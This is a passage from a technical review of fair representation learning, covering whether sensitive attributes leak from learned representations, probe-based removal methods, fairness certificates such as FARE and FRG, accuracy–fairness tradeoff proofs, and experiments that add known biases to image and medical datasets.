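The argument is that anyone who holds Zⁱ could in principle run the layers backwards and reconstruct X.

Cerrato and colleagues write that a layer with one-to-one activation functions always gives different inputs different representations, even when it has fewer outputs than inputs. This is wrong without a further condition on the weights, because a layer first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which can map different people to the same values before the activation function is applied. For example, a layer that computes tanh(x₁ + x₂) gives the same output for (1, 0) and (0, 1), although tanh is one-to-one.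 A layer whose weights on the colour input are all zero discards colour entirely.

A weaker version of the theorem still holds. In a finite dataset, almost any choice of weights gives different people different representations, as tanh(0.7x₁ + 0.31x₂) does for the two inputs above. Only exceptional weights make two people's representations identical. But a fairness penalty is meant to find such weights, so the theorem can't show that the penalty must fail. It makes more sense as a warning that gradient descent is unlikely to find those weights exactly.

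Cerrato and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply to ReLU, the most common activation function, because ReLU turns every negative number into zero and is therefore not one-to-one. When they reran the adversarial method with ReLU, AutoML recovered the attribute about equally well across fairness weights. The leak therefore also occurs where the theorem doesn't apply, so something else must be at least part of the cause. One possible cause, which they take from earlier work on information in neural networks, is that mutual information changes only in jumps when the data are discrete. Small changes to the network's weights then usually leave it unchanged, so gradient descent gets no signal to follow.

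Computers also round numbers. In theory a sigmoid never reaches 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic it outputs exactly 1 for any input above about 17, so everyone above that point gets the same value. DetBinaryMI rounds much more coarsely, allowing only a few values, and its success suggests that coarse rounding can be enough without any randomness.

This experiment did not test whether an attacker can recover more from several random representations of the same person than from one. *FairNVT* (2026), which hides sensitive information in image models by adding noise, also gave the attacker averages of 5 or 50 noisy copies of the same sensitive embedding. Recovery became easier because averaging cancels part of the noise. A vendor who can encode the same person repeatedly may therefore learn more than AutoML could from one copy.

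The last difficulty is that mutual information counts all the information in a representation, however hard it is to extract. Suppose an encoder outputs a score for a digit's shape, rounded to two decimal places, and adds 0.000001 if the background is blue. The output preserves the colour perfectly, but most classifiers would probably fail to detect it. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty too. So even where the theorem holds, it doesn't predict that AutoML will recover the sensitive attribute. When AutoML does recover it, the representation contains that information whether or not the theorem holds. Cerrato and colleagues describe their results as experimental confirmation of the theorem, but the results are much stronger evidence that these representations leak the attribute than that the theorem explains why.

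### When removal damages the task

Even with a better probe, methods that use a probe to decide what to delete can delete the wrong information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows this for adversarial training and null-space projection. Null-space projection trains a linear probe for the attribute, deletes the direction in the representation that the probe uses, and repeats.

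One proof assumes the easiest possible conditions for the probe. The representation already keeps the attribute and the task in separate features, and the attribute's feature alone predicts the attribute perfectly. Even then, the probe may use the task feature if that feature also separates the groups among the people closest to the probe's boundary. This happens because common training objectives favour a wide margin, meaning a large distance between the boundary and the nearest examples.

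Here is an invented example with four people. A positive profession feature means engineer, and a negative one means nurse.

| Person | Gender feature | Profession feature | Profession feature after one projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Female nurse | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Male nurse | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Female engineer | −3 | 1 | 2 |

A probe that uses only the gender feature classifies everyone correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the gender and profession features also classifies everyone correctly, but with a margin of √2 (about 1.41), so training selects it. Projection then removes the sum of the two features. This replaces the profession feature with half the difference between profession and gender, so a classifier that had used only profession now gives the two engineers different scores and can't classify the first two people at all. A second projection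 would remove the only remaining direction and set everyone's features to zero.

Adversarial training fails for a related reason. Several representations can predict the label perfectly while limiting the adversary to the same accuracy. One that encodes the sensitive attribute may separate the labels by a wider margin, in which case training favors it.

The proofs assume a frozen encoder and linear layers, so Kumar and colleagues ran experiments without those restrictions. They used one artificial text dataset and three real ones, on which they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted feature was negation words such as "nobody". To test null-space projection, they started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted feature, so a good removal method should have changed nothing. On MultiNLI, projection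 eventually lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of correlation above zero. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60 per cent.

Kumar and colleagues found that stopping the projection early doesn't avoid the damage. In their artificial data, the unwanted feature was sentence length. When length matched the label 80 per cent of the time and they stopped projecting as accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 per cent, more than before the projection. Adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words in MultiNLI, and it made no significant difference on the Twitter data.

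These experiments also make probe results harder to interpret. As with the coloured digits, a probe can predict a correlated attribute from a representation that contains only the label. Adversarial training on MultiNLI lowered the probe's accuracy to about the level achievable from the label alone, but no further. This doesn't prove that the training removed the attribute's own features, because a representation that still contains them can give the same accuracy.

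Some of the information AutoML recovered in Cerrato and colleagues' study may therefore be about the label, such as income on Adult, which differs between men and women. Recovering that information would not show that a classifier relies on gender itself. Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets avoid this ambiguity, so their smaller percentages are more convincing evidence against adversarial training.

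To find out whether a classifier relies on the attribute, Kumar and colleagues propose looking at the people for whom the usual correlation fails:

Spuriousness score = | 1 − (accuracy on these people ÷ accuracy of a clean classifier on them) |

The clean classifier is trained on data with only one value of the attribute. If it is 80 per cent accurate on these people and the model under test is 60 per cent accurate, the score is 0.25. This score comes close to measuring how the model performs once the correlation is gone, which no probe can measure.

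### Certificates that cover every classifier

Another response to weak probes is to design an encoder for which one can calculate the highest accuracy any probe could reach. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) uses invertible networks, which make it possible to compute exactly how likely each representation is in each group. The best possible probe picks the group in which the representation is more likely, so its accuracy can be calculated from these likelihoods. However, the calculation requires the distribution of the original data in each group, which researchers have to estimate.

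Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) object in *FARE* that reliable estimates of this kind require restrictive assumptions about the data. Their own encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. Its splits favour cells in which most people share a label but the groups are evenly mixed.

With so few possible representations, the best probe is easy to work out. Suppose there are two cells, and the first contains 60 per cent of group 0 and 45 per cent of group 1. The best probe guesses group 0 in the first cell and group 1 in the second. It correctly classifies 60 per cent of group 0 and 55 per cent of group 1, a balanced accuracy of 57.5 per cent, so no classifier that uses this representation can have a parity gap above 0.15. A vendor who approves everyone in the first cell and nobody in the second reaches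 that gap.

These shares come from a sample, so FARE replaces them with upper confidence limits computed on data not used to train the tree. It combines these limits into a certificate that holds with 95 per cent confidence. The certificate covers any classifier, including one that a vendor designs to discriminate. But it assumes that future people come from the same distribution as the sample, and it covers only vendors who have no other data on those people.

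Jovanović and colleagues tested one representation of Health, a set of patient records with age as the sensitive attribute. A small neural network trained on the representation had a parity gap of 26.2 per cent, below the certified upper bound of 39.1 per cent. They then trained 24 other classifiers on it, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had much larger gaps than the first network, but all stayed below the bound.

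This guarantee is real, but the gap it allows is rather large. FARE's best accuracy was up to 1.5 percentage points lower than that of a classifier trained on the raw data, and the losses were sometimes larger on tasks it was not trained for. The certificates were also much looser on those tasks. Among representations chosen to keep the measured gap at or below 0.20 on five new tasks, the certificates ranged from 0.48 to 0.73.

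Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, trained a classifier on the raw data from their version of Health and found a parity gap of about 0.20 on one of these tasks. FARE's certificate for that task was 0.48, so it allowed a gap more than twice as large as the one that arose without any fairness method. They also tested five methods, including FARE, on tasks only weakly related to the training task, and some of the supposedly fair representations led to larger gaps than the raw data did.

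Using more cells keeps more information for new tasks but leaves fewer people in each cell for estimating the shares. Pouget and colleagues found that FARE's certificate generally cannot be computed with more than 200 cells.

With FARE, the user learns the certificate only after training the representation. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRG, which lets the user set the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level before training. FRG trains a variational autoencoder on one part of the data, along with an adversary that predicts the attribute from the autoencoder's output. It then uses a separate part of the data to calculate a confidence limit for the adversary's parity gap. If the limit is below the user's threshold, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution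 Found" and doesn't try again on the same data, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

Luo and colleagues ran each setting 20 times on Adult, Health and a newer census dataset, at 90 per cent confidence. FRG returned a solution in at least 90 per cent of runs and kept the gap below the threshold in at least 90 per cent. Other methods, including LAFTR and CFair, often exceeded the threshold on test data even when they had met it on validation data. FARE also kept the gap below the threshold, but the upper bounds it certified were often several times larger than the threshold, and it tended to predict the labels less well than FRG.

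FRG's advantage depends on a strong assumption, because its theorem requires the best possible adversary and Luo and colleagues substitute a network that they train. The statistical test accounts for sampling error, but it measures only the gap that this network can produce, which is again a lower bound on the gap a better classifier could produce. Training the adversary separately avoids the problem that Elazar and Goldberg found, in which the encoder learns to defeat one particular adversary. It doesn't limit the gap that a vendor with a stronger model could produce, whereas FARE's certificate does. Luo and colleagues also considered upper bounds that need no adversary, but found them too loose to leave a useful representation.

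## Proofs about when removing sensitive information costs accuracy

Certificates such as FARE's limit how unequal the predictions from a representation can be. Other proofs concern the accuracy that a classifier must lose when its representation hides group membership.

### A lower limit on errors under demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

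Error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ | p₀ − p₁ |

Suppose the classifier gives positive predictions to the same share r of each group, and let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of groups 0 and 1 whose true label is positive. With no mistakes in group 0, the share of positive predictions there would be p₀. Each mistake changes the number of positive predictions by only one, so the error rate in group 0 is at least |p₀ − r|. Likewise, the error rate in group 1 is at least |p₁ − r|. By the triangle inequality, the two error rates add up to at least |p₀ − p₁|.

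Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 30 and 10 per cent, and a classifier must approve the same number in each group. If it approves 10 in each, it misses at least 20 of the 30 positives in group 0. If it approves 30 in each, it wrongly approves at least 20 people in group 1. If it approves 20 in each, it makes at least 10 mistakes in each group. The two error rates always sum to at least 20 per cent, so at least one group has an error rate of 10 per cent or more, however good the network and however large the training set.

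Overall accuracy can hide this loss, because the limit gives both groups equal weight whatever their size. In Zhao and Gordon's version of Adult, 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women are high earners, so under parity the error rates for men and women must sum to at least 19.7 per cent. Women make up about a third of the records, so a classifier that made all its mistakes about women could satisfy parity with an overall error rate of only 6.4 per cent.

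If a classifier satisfies parity only approximately, the lower limit on the sum of the two groups' error rates falls to | p₀ − p₁ | minus the parity gap. A version for representations instead subtracts the largest gap that any classifier using Z could have. This equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 for the best possible probe of the sensitive attribute. If that probe reaches 55 per cent, the largest gap is 0.1, so with base rates of 30 and 10 per cent the error rates must sum to at least 10 per cent.

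Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on Adult with an adversary that tried to predict gender. The fourth column shows the limit implied by each network's parity gap.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Lower limit on the sum | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 8.4% | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 16.5% | 0.032 |
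| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 16.9% | 0.028 |

At a weight of 5, the adversary removed most of the parity gap and raised the sum of the error rates by only two points. The lower limit on error rose by almost 16 points, but the plain network's error was already above it because census columns predict income imperfectly. So the limit matters most for tasks where a classifier could otherwise be very accurate. Raising the weight to 50 added another 6.5 points to the sum and hardly improved parity. The proof does not require this increase, which probably comes from the training method.

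Equalised odds has no comparable limit, since a perfect classifier satisfies it. The same is true of equal accuracy across groups, as Zhao and colleagues note in their paper on CFair. Zhao and Gordon prove that hiding the group brings the groups' error rates close together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. In their experiment, however, the gap between men's and women's error rates barely changed, from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 at the adversary's highest weight.

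The limit depends on the data used to test the classifier. In the coloured training data, 90 per cent of red digits and 10 per cent of blue digits are even, so a classifier that satisfies parity on that data must have error rates for the two colours that sum to at least 80 per cent. In the balanced test data, the base rates are equal, so the limit is zero. Whether parity must reduce accuracy therefore depends on whether the base rates still differ where people use the model.

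### Three ways a dataset can be biased

Jones and colleagues make this dependence explicit in their paper, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They divide the input X into task features, X_T, which the disease causes, and attribute features, X_S, which the sensitive attribute causes. In a chest X-ray, a shadow on the lung would be a task feature and breast tissue an attribute feature. A dataset is unbiased if the attribute features add nothing to a prediction from the task features:

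P(Y | X_T, X_S) = P(Y | X_T)

This condition can fail because the groups differ in how the disease looks, how common it is or how patients get their labels. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives two medical examples of each kind of difference, one where a model should ignore the difference and one where it should use it.

| Difference between groups | A model should ignore it | A model should use it |
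|---|---|---|
| Presentation: how the disease looks | Doctors in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of the disease | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs |
| Prevalence: how common the disease is | Unequal access to dermatology clinics distorts how often skin biopsies find disease in each racial group | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people |
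| Annotation: how patients get their labels | A language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and is less reliable in some languages | Doctors take age into account when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases |

The attribute can improve predictions when prevalence differs between groups. Suppose 30 per cent of group 0 and 10 per cent of group 1 have a disease, and an ambiguous mark on a scan is twice as common in people with the disease as in people without it. A patient with the mark then has a 46 per cent chance of having the disease in group 0 and an 18 per cent chance in group 1. Inferring the patient's group from the rest of the scan would therefore improve the prediction, though it would add nothing if the mark proved the disease.

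The two examples in each row can produce identical data, so no algorithm can tell from the training set alone whether to remove the attribute. As a rough test, *No Fair Lunch* suggests imagining an unbiased setting where the model will be used and considering whether the attribute would still be linked to the outcome. By this test, an Alzheimer's model should keep age, and its developers may even need to supply the patient's age if the model cannot infer it well enough from the scan.

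### Effective and harmless

The aim that Zemel and colleagues set in 2013 has two halves, losing information about the group and keeping everything else. Jones and colleagues call a representation effective if it achieves the first and harmless if it achieves the second. With Z_plain for the representation from plain training and Z_fair for the one from fair representation learning, their definitions are

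Effective: I(A; Z_plain) > I(A; Z_fair) = 0, in the training data

Harmless: I(Y; Z_fair) = I(Y; X_T, X_S), in the test data

An effective representation contains no information about the group, although plain training would have encoded some. A harmless one keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the label. The proof that both cannot hold on the same distribution goes as follows:

1. A fair encoder can use only task features, because attribute features would reveal the group.
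2. An ideal plain model uses a feature only if it helps to predict the label. Its representation therefore contains information about the group exactly when the training data are biased.
3. If a fair representation is effective, plain training must have encoded the group, so the training data are biased.
4. If a fair representation is harmless, the task features it uses must be enough to predict the label as well as the whole input does, so the test data are unbiased.
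5. One distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased. If a representation is effective and harmless, the training and test data must come from different distributions.

In the example of the ambiguous mark, a model that uses only the mark must give everyone who has it the same probability, which is 33 per cent if the groups are equally large. On test data with the same base rates as the training data, this is worse than the 46 and 18 per cent that plain training would learn. But suppose unequal access to clinics produced the difference between the groups, and the disease affects 20 per cent of both groups where doctors will use the model. Then 33 per cent is correct for everyone with the mark, and the probabilities from plain training are wrong for both groups.

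Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, later restated the result, calling fair representation learning "futile" when performance matters and the training and test data share a distribution. They explain that preventing a model from using information can only make it worse, unless that information is entirely spurious and will stop being predictive at test time.

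### What this means for random splits

Most benchmarks split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so both sets have the same distribution. Under the theorem, a fairness method then either has no sensitive information to remove or loses accuracy by removing it. Zong and colleagues found no method significantly better than plain training on medical images, which is roughly what the theorem predicts. Their result is weak evidence about whether the methods can remove a spurious correlation, because removing one would not have improved scores on their benchmark.

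A loss of accuracy on a random split is just as hard to interpret. The shape rule for coloured digits is also less accurate than the colour rule when the test digits are coloured the same way as the training digits. Random splits can still show whether predictions are equal across groups and whether a probe recovers the attribute. Reddy and colleagues trained on correlated colours and tested on balanced ones, so the theorem does not apply to their main results.

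The theorem also doesn't quantify the loss of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error does, but only for demographic parity, and on Adult it was far below the networks' errors.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The ideal plain model has unlimited data and uses only features that help. In the coloured digits data, a digit's shape determines whether it is even, so colour adds nothing once the shape is known. Apart from illegible digits, the training set is therefore unbiased by the definition above, even when 99 per cent of the digits follow the colour rule. The ideal model would ignore colour, but the CNN that Reddy and colleagues trained on this set relied mainly on it.

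Jones and colleagues acknowledge that fair representation learning might help even on a random split if the model underfits or has too little data, because a constraint can steer it away from useless features. They doubt this matters much for large networks trained on large datasets.

The digits are also a problem for the claim that plain training encodes the group only when the data are biased, since even a representation of shape alone reveals colour in the training set. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* makes the general point that features needed for the task can identify the group whenever symptoms or prevalence differ between groups. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error Through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (Shi et al., 2025) allows for this overlap by dividing features into label-relevant, sensitive and shared parts.

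A fair encoder also does not have to ignore attribute features. Suppose a measurement averages ten points higher in men than in women but otherwise has the same distribution, and a disease depends on how far patients fall below the average for their sex. An encoder can infer each patient's sex and subtract that average. Its output then has the same distribution in both sexes and keeps all the information needed for the diagnosis. If plain training had encoded the measurement and the sex separately, the new representation would be both effective and harmless on a single distribution, a combination the theorem is supposed to rule out.

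A narrower version of the result holds without dividing the features. Suppose the plain representation contains only the probability of the label given the input, P(Y = 1 | X). Any harmless representation must determine this probability, since otherwise it would have lost useful information. If the harmless representation is also independent of A, then so is the probability, and the plain representation had no information about the group to remove.

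Real networks usually encode more than this probability, so it may sometimes be possible to remove the attribute without reducing accuracy. But no representation can improve on a plain model that already predicts the correct probabilities. With enough data, the practical conclusion of Jones and colleagues about accuracy on random splits therefore still holds despite these objections.

### What remains open when the distribution changes

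The theorem shows that fair representation learning can be both effective and harmless only if the distribution changes, but not that the method helps when it does. According to Jones and Glocker, proving that it helps would require showing that training recovers the true task features from the image, which is impossible without fairly strong assumptions.

When prevalence differs between groups, no useful predictor can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the same for representations. In this case, features that have the same distribution in both groups, overall and within each label class, carry no information about the label. Suppose a representation of the coloured digits depends only on shape, and red and blue even digits have the same distribution of shapes, as do red and blue odd digits. The representation then has the same distribution for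 both colours within each label class. If it is also independent of colour in training, it cannot distinguish even digits from odd ones, on either the original colours or balanced ones.

*No Fair Lunch* suggested that fair representation learning may suit unfair differences in prevalence, and cited promising results with adversarial training. By this argument, any benefit there probably comes from incomplete removal or from encoders that also use the attribute. Jones and colleagues later found that fair representation learning helped little when they made the disease rarer in one group.

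Incomplete removal costs less. For a binary classifier, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that in each group

| TPR − FPR | ≤ (parity gap + larger of the two odds gaps) / | p₀ − p₁ |

With base rates of 30 and 10 per cent, the gaps on the right must add up to at least 0.14 to keep a difference of 0.7 between the true and false positive rates. The shape rule meets this limit exactly in the original colours, because its odds gaps are zero. Matsui Smola and Smola also tested LFR, an adversarial method and a variational method on two income datasets and COMPAS. Most of the resulting classifiers were well below the limit, so they were less informative than their remaining unfairness allowed.

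Aligning the groups within each label class, as CFair does, avoids the conflict with base rates. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* proves that this alignment still holds when prevalence changes, provided that the inputs for each combination of label and group keep the same distribution. Overall independence generally does not hold after such a change. In the same paper's experiments on the Adult dataset, training for overall independence lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79 and widened the equalised odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40. Within-class alignment lowered the AUC only to 0.86 and narrowed the gap to 0.08.

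Within-class alignment has trouble when the disease looks different in the two groups. If patients in one group usually arrive at a later stage, aligning all the sick patients gives people with different severities the same representation. Alignment also does some harm on a random split if base rates differ and the input reveals the group, unless the label is perfectly predictable. When the input reveals the group, the true probability of the label is calibrated in both groups, so that, for example, 30 per cent of the people given a probability of 30 per cent in each group turn out to be positive. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates differ, only a perfect score can be calibrated in this way and also have the same distribution in both groups within each label class.

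The right kind of independence therefore depends on how the data arose. Behnam and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* about models trained on data from several hospitals, where the hospital acts as the sensitive attribute. If the disease causes the features, the representation should be independent of the hospital within each label class. If the features cause the outcome and share a hidden cause with other features, the relationship between representation and outcome should be the same in every hospital. The representation should be independent of the hospital overall only in a third structure, where a hidden factor affects both the outcome and some of the features. Imposing the wrong condition can discard features that predict the outcome.

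Behnam and Wang's method selects among these conditions automatically by measuring how badly a predictive representation violates each one. Its limits reduce the apparent conflict with *No Fair Lunch*. The method assumes that one of the three structures is correct, and it needs training data from environments that differ in several ways, which a single dataset rarely provides. It also could not be used to decide whether a model should keep using age, because a legitimate link and a spurious one can have the same structure.

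We therefore mostly need experiments to find out whether removing sensitive information helps after a distribution shift, but these are awkward to run on real data. They require a biased training set and an unbiased test set, and, as Jones and colleagues point out, anyone who had unbiased data could train on it instead.

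## Experiments that add a known bias to real images

Researchers can add a bias to real images by making some attribute correlate with the label in the training set, then test on images without that correlation. They can also train a network on the same images without the added correlation, which shows how much harm the correlation does. This design favours fairness methods in one respect, because most of them receive a correct label for the exact feature the researchers altered, which people with naturally biased data seldom have.

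### Colour and greyscale photographs

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10S, a dataset with a known colour bias made from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each class has 5,000 training images. In five classes, 95 per cent of these are in colour and the rest are grey, and in the other five the proportions are reversed. The test set contains every standard test image twice, once in colour and once in grey.

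A ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, was 89.0 per cent accurate on the colour test images after plain training on CIFAR-10S. The same kind of network trained only on grey images reached 93.0 per cent on those colour images. The CIFAR-10S training images contain strictly more information than the grey ones, so the four-point loss must come from the correlation.

| Method | Accuracy, colour | Accuracy, grey | Mean accuracy | Colour imbalance in predictions |
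|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 89.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 57% |
| Oversampling rare combinations | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 57% |
| Adversarial, confusion loss | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.8% | 60% |
| Adversarial, gradient reversal | 84.6% | 83.5% | 84.1% | 59% |
| Domain-discriminative | 91.2% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 54% |
| Domain-independent | 92.4% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 50% |

The last column shows what share of the test images a network assigns to each class belong to the more common type in that group, colour or grey, averaged over the classes. The ideal is 50 per cent. The two adversarial methods did worse than plain training on both accuracy and this measure, so their lower accuracy did not bring more equal predictions.

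The two best methods keep the information about colour. The domain-discriminative network predicts which of the 20 combinations of class and image type (colour or grey) an image belongs to, then corrects for how often each combination occurred in training. The domain-independent network has one encoder and two classifiers, one trained on colour images and one on grey. At test time it adds the two classifiers' scores for each class, so it does not need the image type as an input.

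Adding the scores helps because the classifiers are biased towards opposite sets of classes. Each mostly colour class makes up 19 per cent of the colour training images, and each mostly grey class makes up 1 per cent. The colour classifier therefore favours the mostly colour classes, the grey classifier favours the mostly grey classes by the same margin, and the two biases cancel. When Wang and colleagues used only the classifier that matched the test image, accuracy was 88.9 per cent, even with a correction for these frequencies. Their explanation is that this classifier cannot use what the other one learned about classes that were rare in its own training images.

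### Why removing colour did harm

Wang and colleagues blame redundant encodings, where information the task needs also reveals the protected attribute. In their example, a bank that wanted to hide a loan applicant's sex completely would also have to hide that she works as a nurse, although her job is relevant to the loan.

In CIFAR-10S, class is a redundant encoding of colour, because it predicts whether a training image is in colour or grey with 95 per cent accuracy. If an encoder treats colour and grey images of the same class alike, it can fully defeat the adversary only by making the five mostly colour classes indistinguishable from the five mostly grey ones. In the trained networks, adversarial training only partly removed the colour information. A linear probe distinguished colour from grey images with 99.0 per cent accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2 per cent after it.

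Wang and colleagues' second piece of evidence is less convincing. They trained a network only on colour images, and a linear probe on its representation could still distinguish colour images from grey ones 82 per cent of the time. They infer that this information arises naturally and that forcing it out would harm classification. But the network trained on grey images classified colour photographs with 93.0 per cent accuracy. Converting every image to grey, in both training and testing, would remove the attribute entirely and would probably still beat every method in the table. The harm more likely comes from the correlation between colour and class, or from adversarial training itself, than from the loss of colour information.

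The result also held when Wang and colleagues replaced the grey images with small pictures of the same classes from ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. Plain training was 79.4 per cent accurate, the two adversarial methods 74.1 and 73.1 per cent, and the domain-independent network 83.5 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also tested the methods on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which attributes such as smiling already correlate with gender. They weighted the test images so that men and women counted equally. Mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positive images above negative ones, was 74.7 per cent for plain training, 71.9 for adversarial training and 76.3 for the domain-independent network. Oversampling, which had barely helped on CIFAR-10S, did best with 77.6. They attribute this to CelebA's size and milder imbalance, which make it harder to overfit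 the repeated images. Adversarial training therefore did poorly on a natural correlation too, but the other methods ranked differently than on CIFAR-10S.

### Successes on coloured digits

Other researchers have reported that removal works well. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) gave each of the ten digits its own average colour in the training images, with some random variation, and tested on digits whose average colour they picked at random. They trained an encoder against an adversary to make the adversary's guesses about colour both wrong and uncertain. At every level of colour variation, the method was more accurate than plain training and about as accurate as a network trained and tested on grey digits.

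Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021), in *EnD*, used digits on coloured backgrounds and no adversary. They added two penalties to the task loss:

Penalty = α × (similarity between images with the same colour) + β × (1 − similarity between images of the same digit with different colours)

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two representations, in absolute value for the first term, averaged over pairs of images. The first term spreads out images that share a colour, and the second pulls together images that share only a digit. On a test set with no link between colour and digit, the results were:

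| Share of training digits with their usual colour | Plain training | EnD |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 96.0% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 93.9% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 83.7% |
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 52.3% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent, so at the strongest correlation plain training learned almost nothing except colour.

Jones and colleagues contrast these successes on simple digits with the failure on the more complex CIFAR-10S. Complexity alone can't explain the difference, because Kim and colleagues also succeeded with real photographs. They trained on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested on dark dogs and bright cats. Their method was 90.3 per cent accurate, compared with 75.0 per cent for plain training. Their network was pretrained on ImageNet, while Wang and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

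The room for improvement also differed. Plain training on CIFAR-10S was within about five points of the network trained on grey images, so even modest damage from an adversary would outweigh the benefit. On the digits, plain training sometimes lost 80 points or more, so a method could do considerable damage and still improve on it. The room for improvement cannot be judged from the strength of the correlation alone. With a 99 per cent correlation, the plain network of Tartaglione and colleagues was 89 per cent accurate, whereas the CNN that Reddy and colleagues trained to separate even digits from odd ones was 56 per cent accurate.

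It is also doubtful that these methods succeeded by removing the attribute. Kim and colleagues write that, by the end of training, their representation contains too little information to predict the unwanted attribute. But every dog in their training set was bright and every cat dark, so any representation that separates the training dogs from the training cats also separates the bright animals from the dark ones. The benefit must come from pushing the representation towards other features, while leaving it far from independent of brightness.

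Most of EnD's benefit came from the term that pulls together images of the same digit in different colours. At 99.7 per cent correlation between digit and colour, Tartaglione and colleagues reached 75.4 per cent accuracy with only that term and 45.7 per cent with only the term that spreads out images of the same colour. The more effective term resembles the alignment within classes in CFair, and it needs at least a few digits with unusual colours.

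Gains were smaller when the attribute shared features with the task. Kim and colleagues trained networks to predict gender from photographs of women under 30 and men of 40 or over. On older women and younger men, their method raised accuracy from 59.9 to 68.0 per cent, still too close to guessing to be useful. They suggest that unlearning colour is purely beneficial because colour is irrelevant to a digit's identity, whereas age and gender are not fully independent, so removing one can remove part of the other.

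### Three kinds of bias in medical images

Jones and colleagues tested removal on medical images, after proving that it cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data share a distribution. They used five datasets with eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, each with a yes-or-no disease label and two groups. Group 1 consisted of women, non-white patients, people of 60 or over, or people with darker skin, depending on the attribute. They left Group 0 unaltered and biased the training data against Group 1 in one of three ways:

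- **Presentation:** they reduced the sharpness of half of Group 1's positive images.
- **Prevalence:** they dropped half of Group 1's positive cases.
- **Annotation:** they relabelled half of Group 1's positive cases as negative.

The experiments compared plain training with the adversarial method of Kim and colleagues and with CFair. Eleven combinations, four versions of the training data (including the original), three methods and five random seeds gave 660 training runs. The test data were always unaltered.

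With the original training data, adversarial removal never noticeably raised accuracy for either group, as the theorem predicts. With biased training data, it helped Group 1 only when the bias was in presentation and the images made group membership easy to detect. It gave little benefit when the bias came from dropped or mislabelled cases. When group membership was hard to detect, it substantially lowered accuracy for both groups.

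### The role of subgroup separability

In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) had already measured how easily a network can detect group membership in these datasets. They trained classifiers to predict the sensitive attribute from the raw images and measured subgroup separability by the classifiers' AUC.

| Dataset | Images | AUC for predicting each attribute |
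|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Retina | Sex 0.64, age 0.81 |
| HAM10000 | Skin | Sex 0.72, age 0.80 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | Skin type 0.89 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | Age 0.92, race 0.94, sex 0.98 |
| MIMIC | Chest X-rays | Age 0.93, race 0.95, sex 0.99 |

Separability matters because a model's prediction for an image X is a weighted average of what it would predict for each group:

P(Y | X) = Σ_a P(Y | X, A = a) × P(A = a | X)

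Suppose a patient's image indicates a 90 per cent chance of disease, the two groups are equally large and equally ill, and half of Group 1's positive cases are mislabelled as negative. In the training data, the chance of a positive label for such an image is then 90 per cent in Group 0 and 45 per cent in Group 1. If the model can tell a patient's group from the image, it will predict disease in Group 0 but not in Group 1. If it can't, it will estimate 67.5 per cent for everyone and correctly predict disease in both groups.

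The 2023 study added a known bias by mislabelling a quarter of Group 1's positive cases. With plain training, accuracy did not fall significantly in the five combinations with an AUC below 0.9. In the chest X-rays, accuracy fell more for Group 1 as separability rose, while Group 0 was mostly unharmed. Probing the representations showed that networks trained on the biased labels encoded more about the group when the images contained more information about it. There was no significant association after training on the original labels.

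When separability is low, plain training produces little bias to correct, so removing group information mainly does harm. Jones and colleagues suggest that it also does more harm in this case, because features that weakly indicate the group may be entangled with features of the disease.

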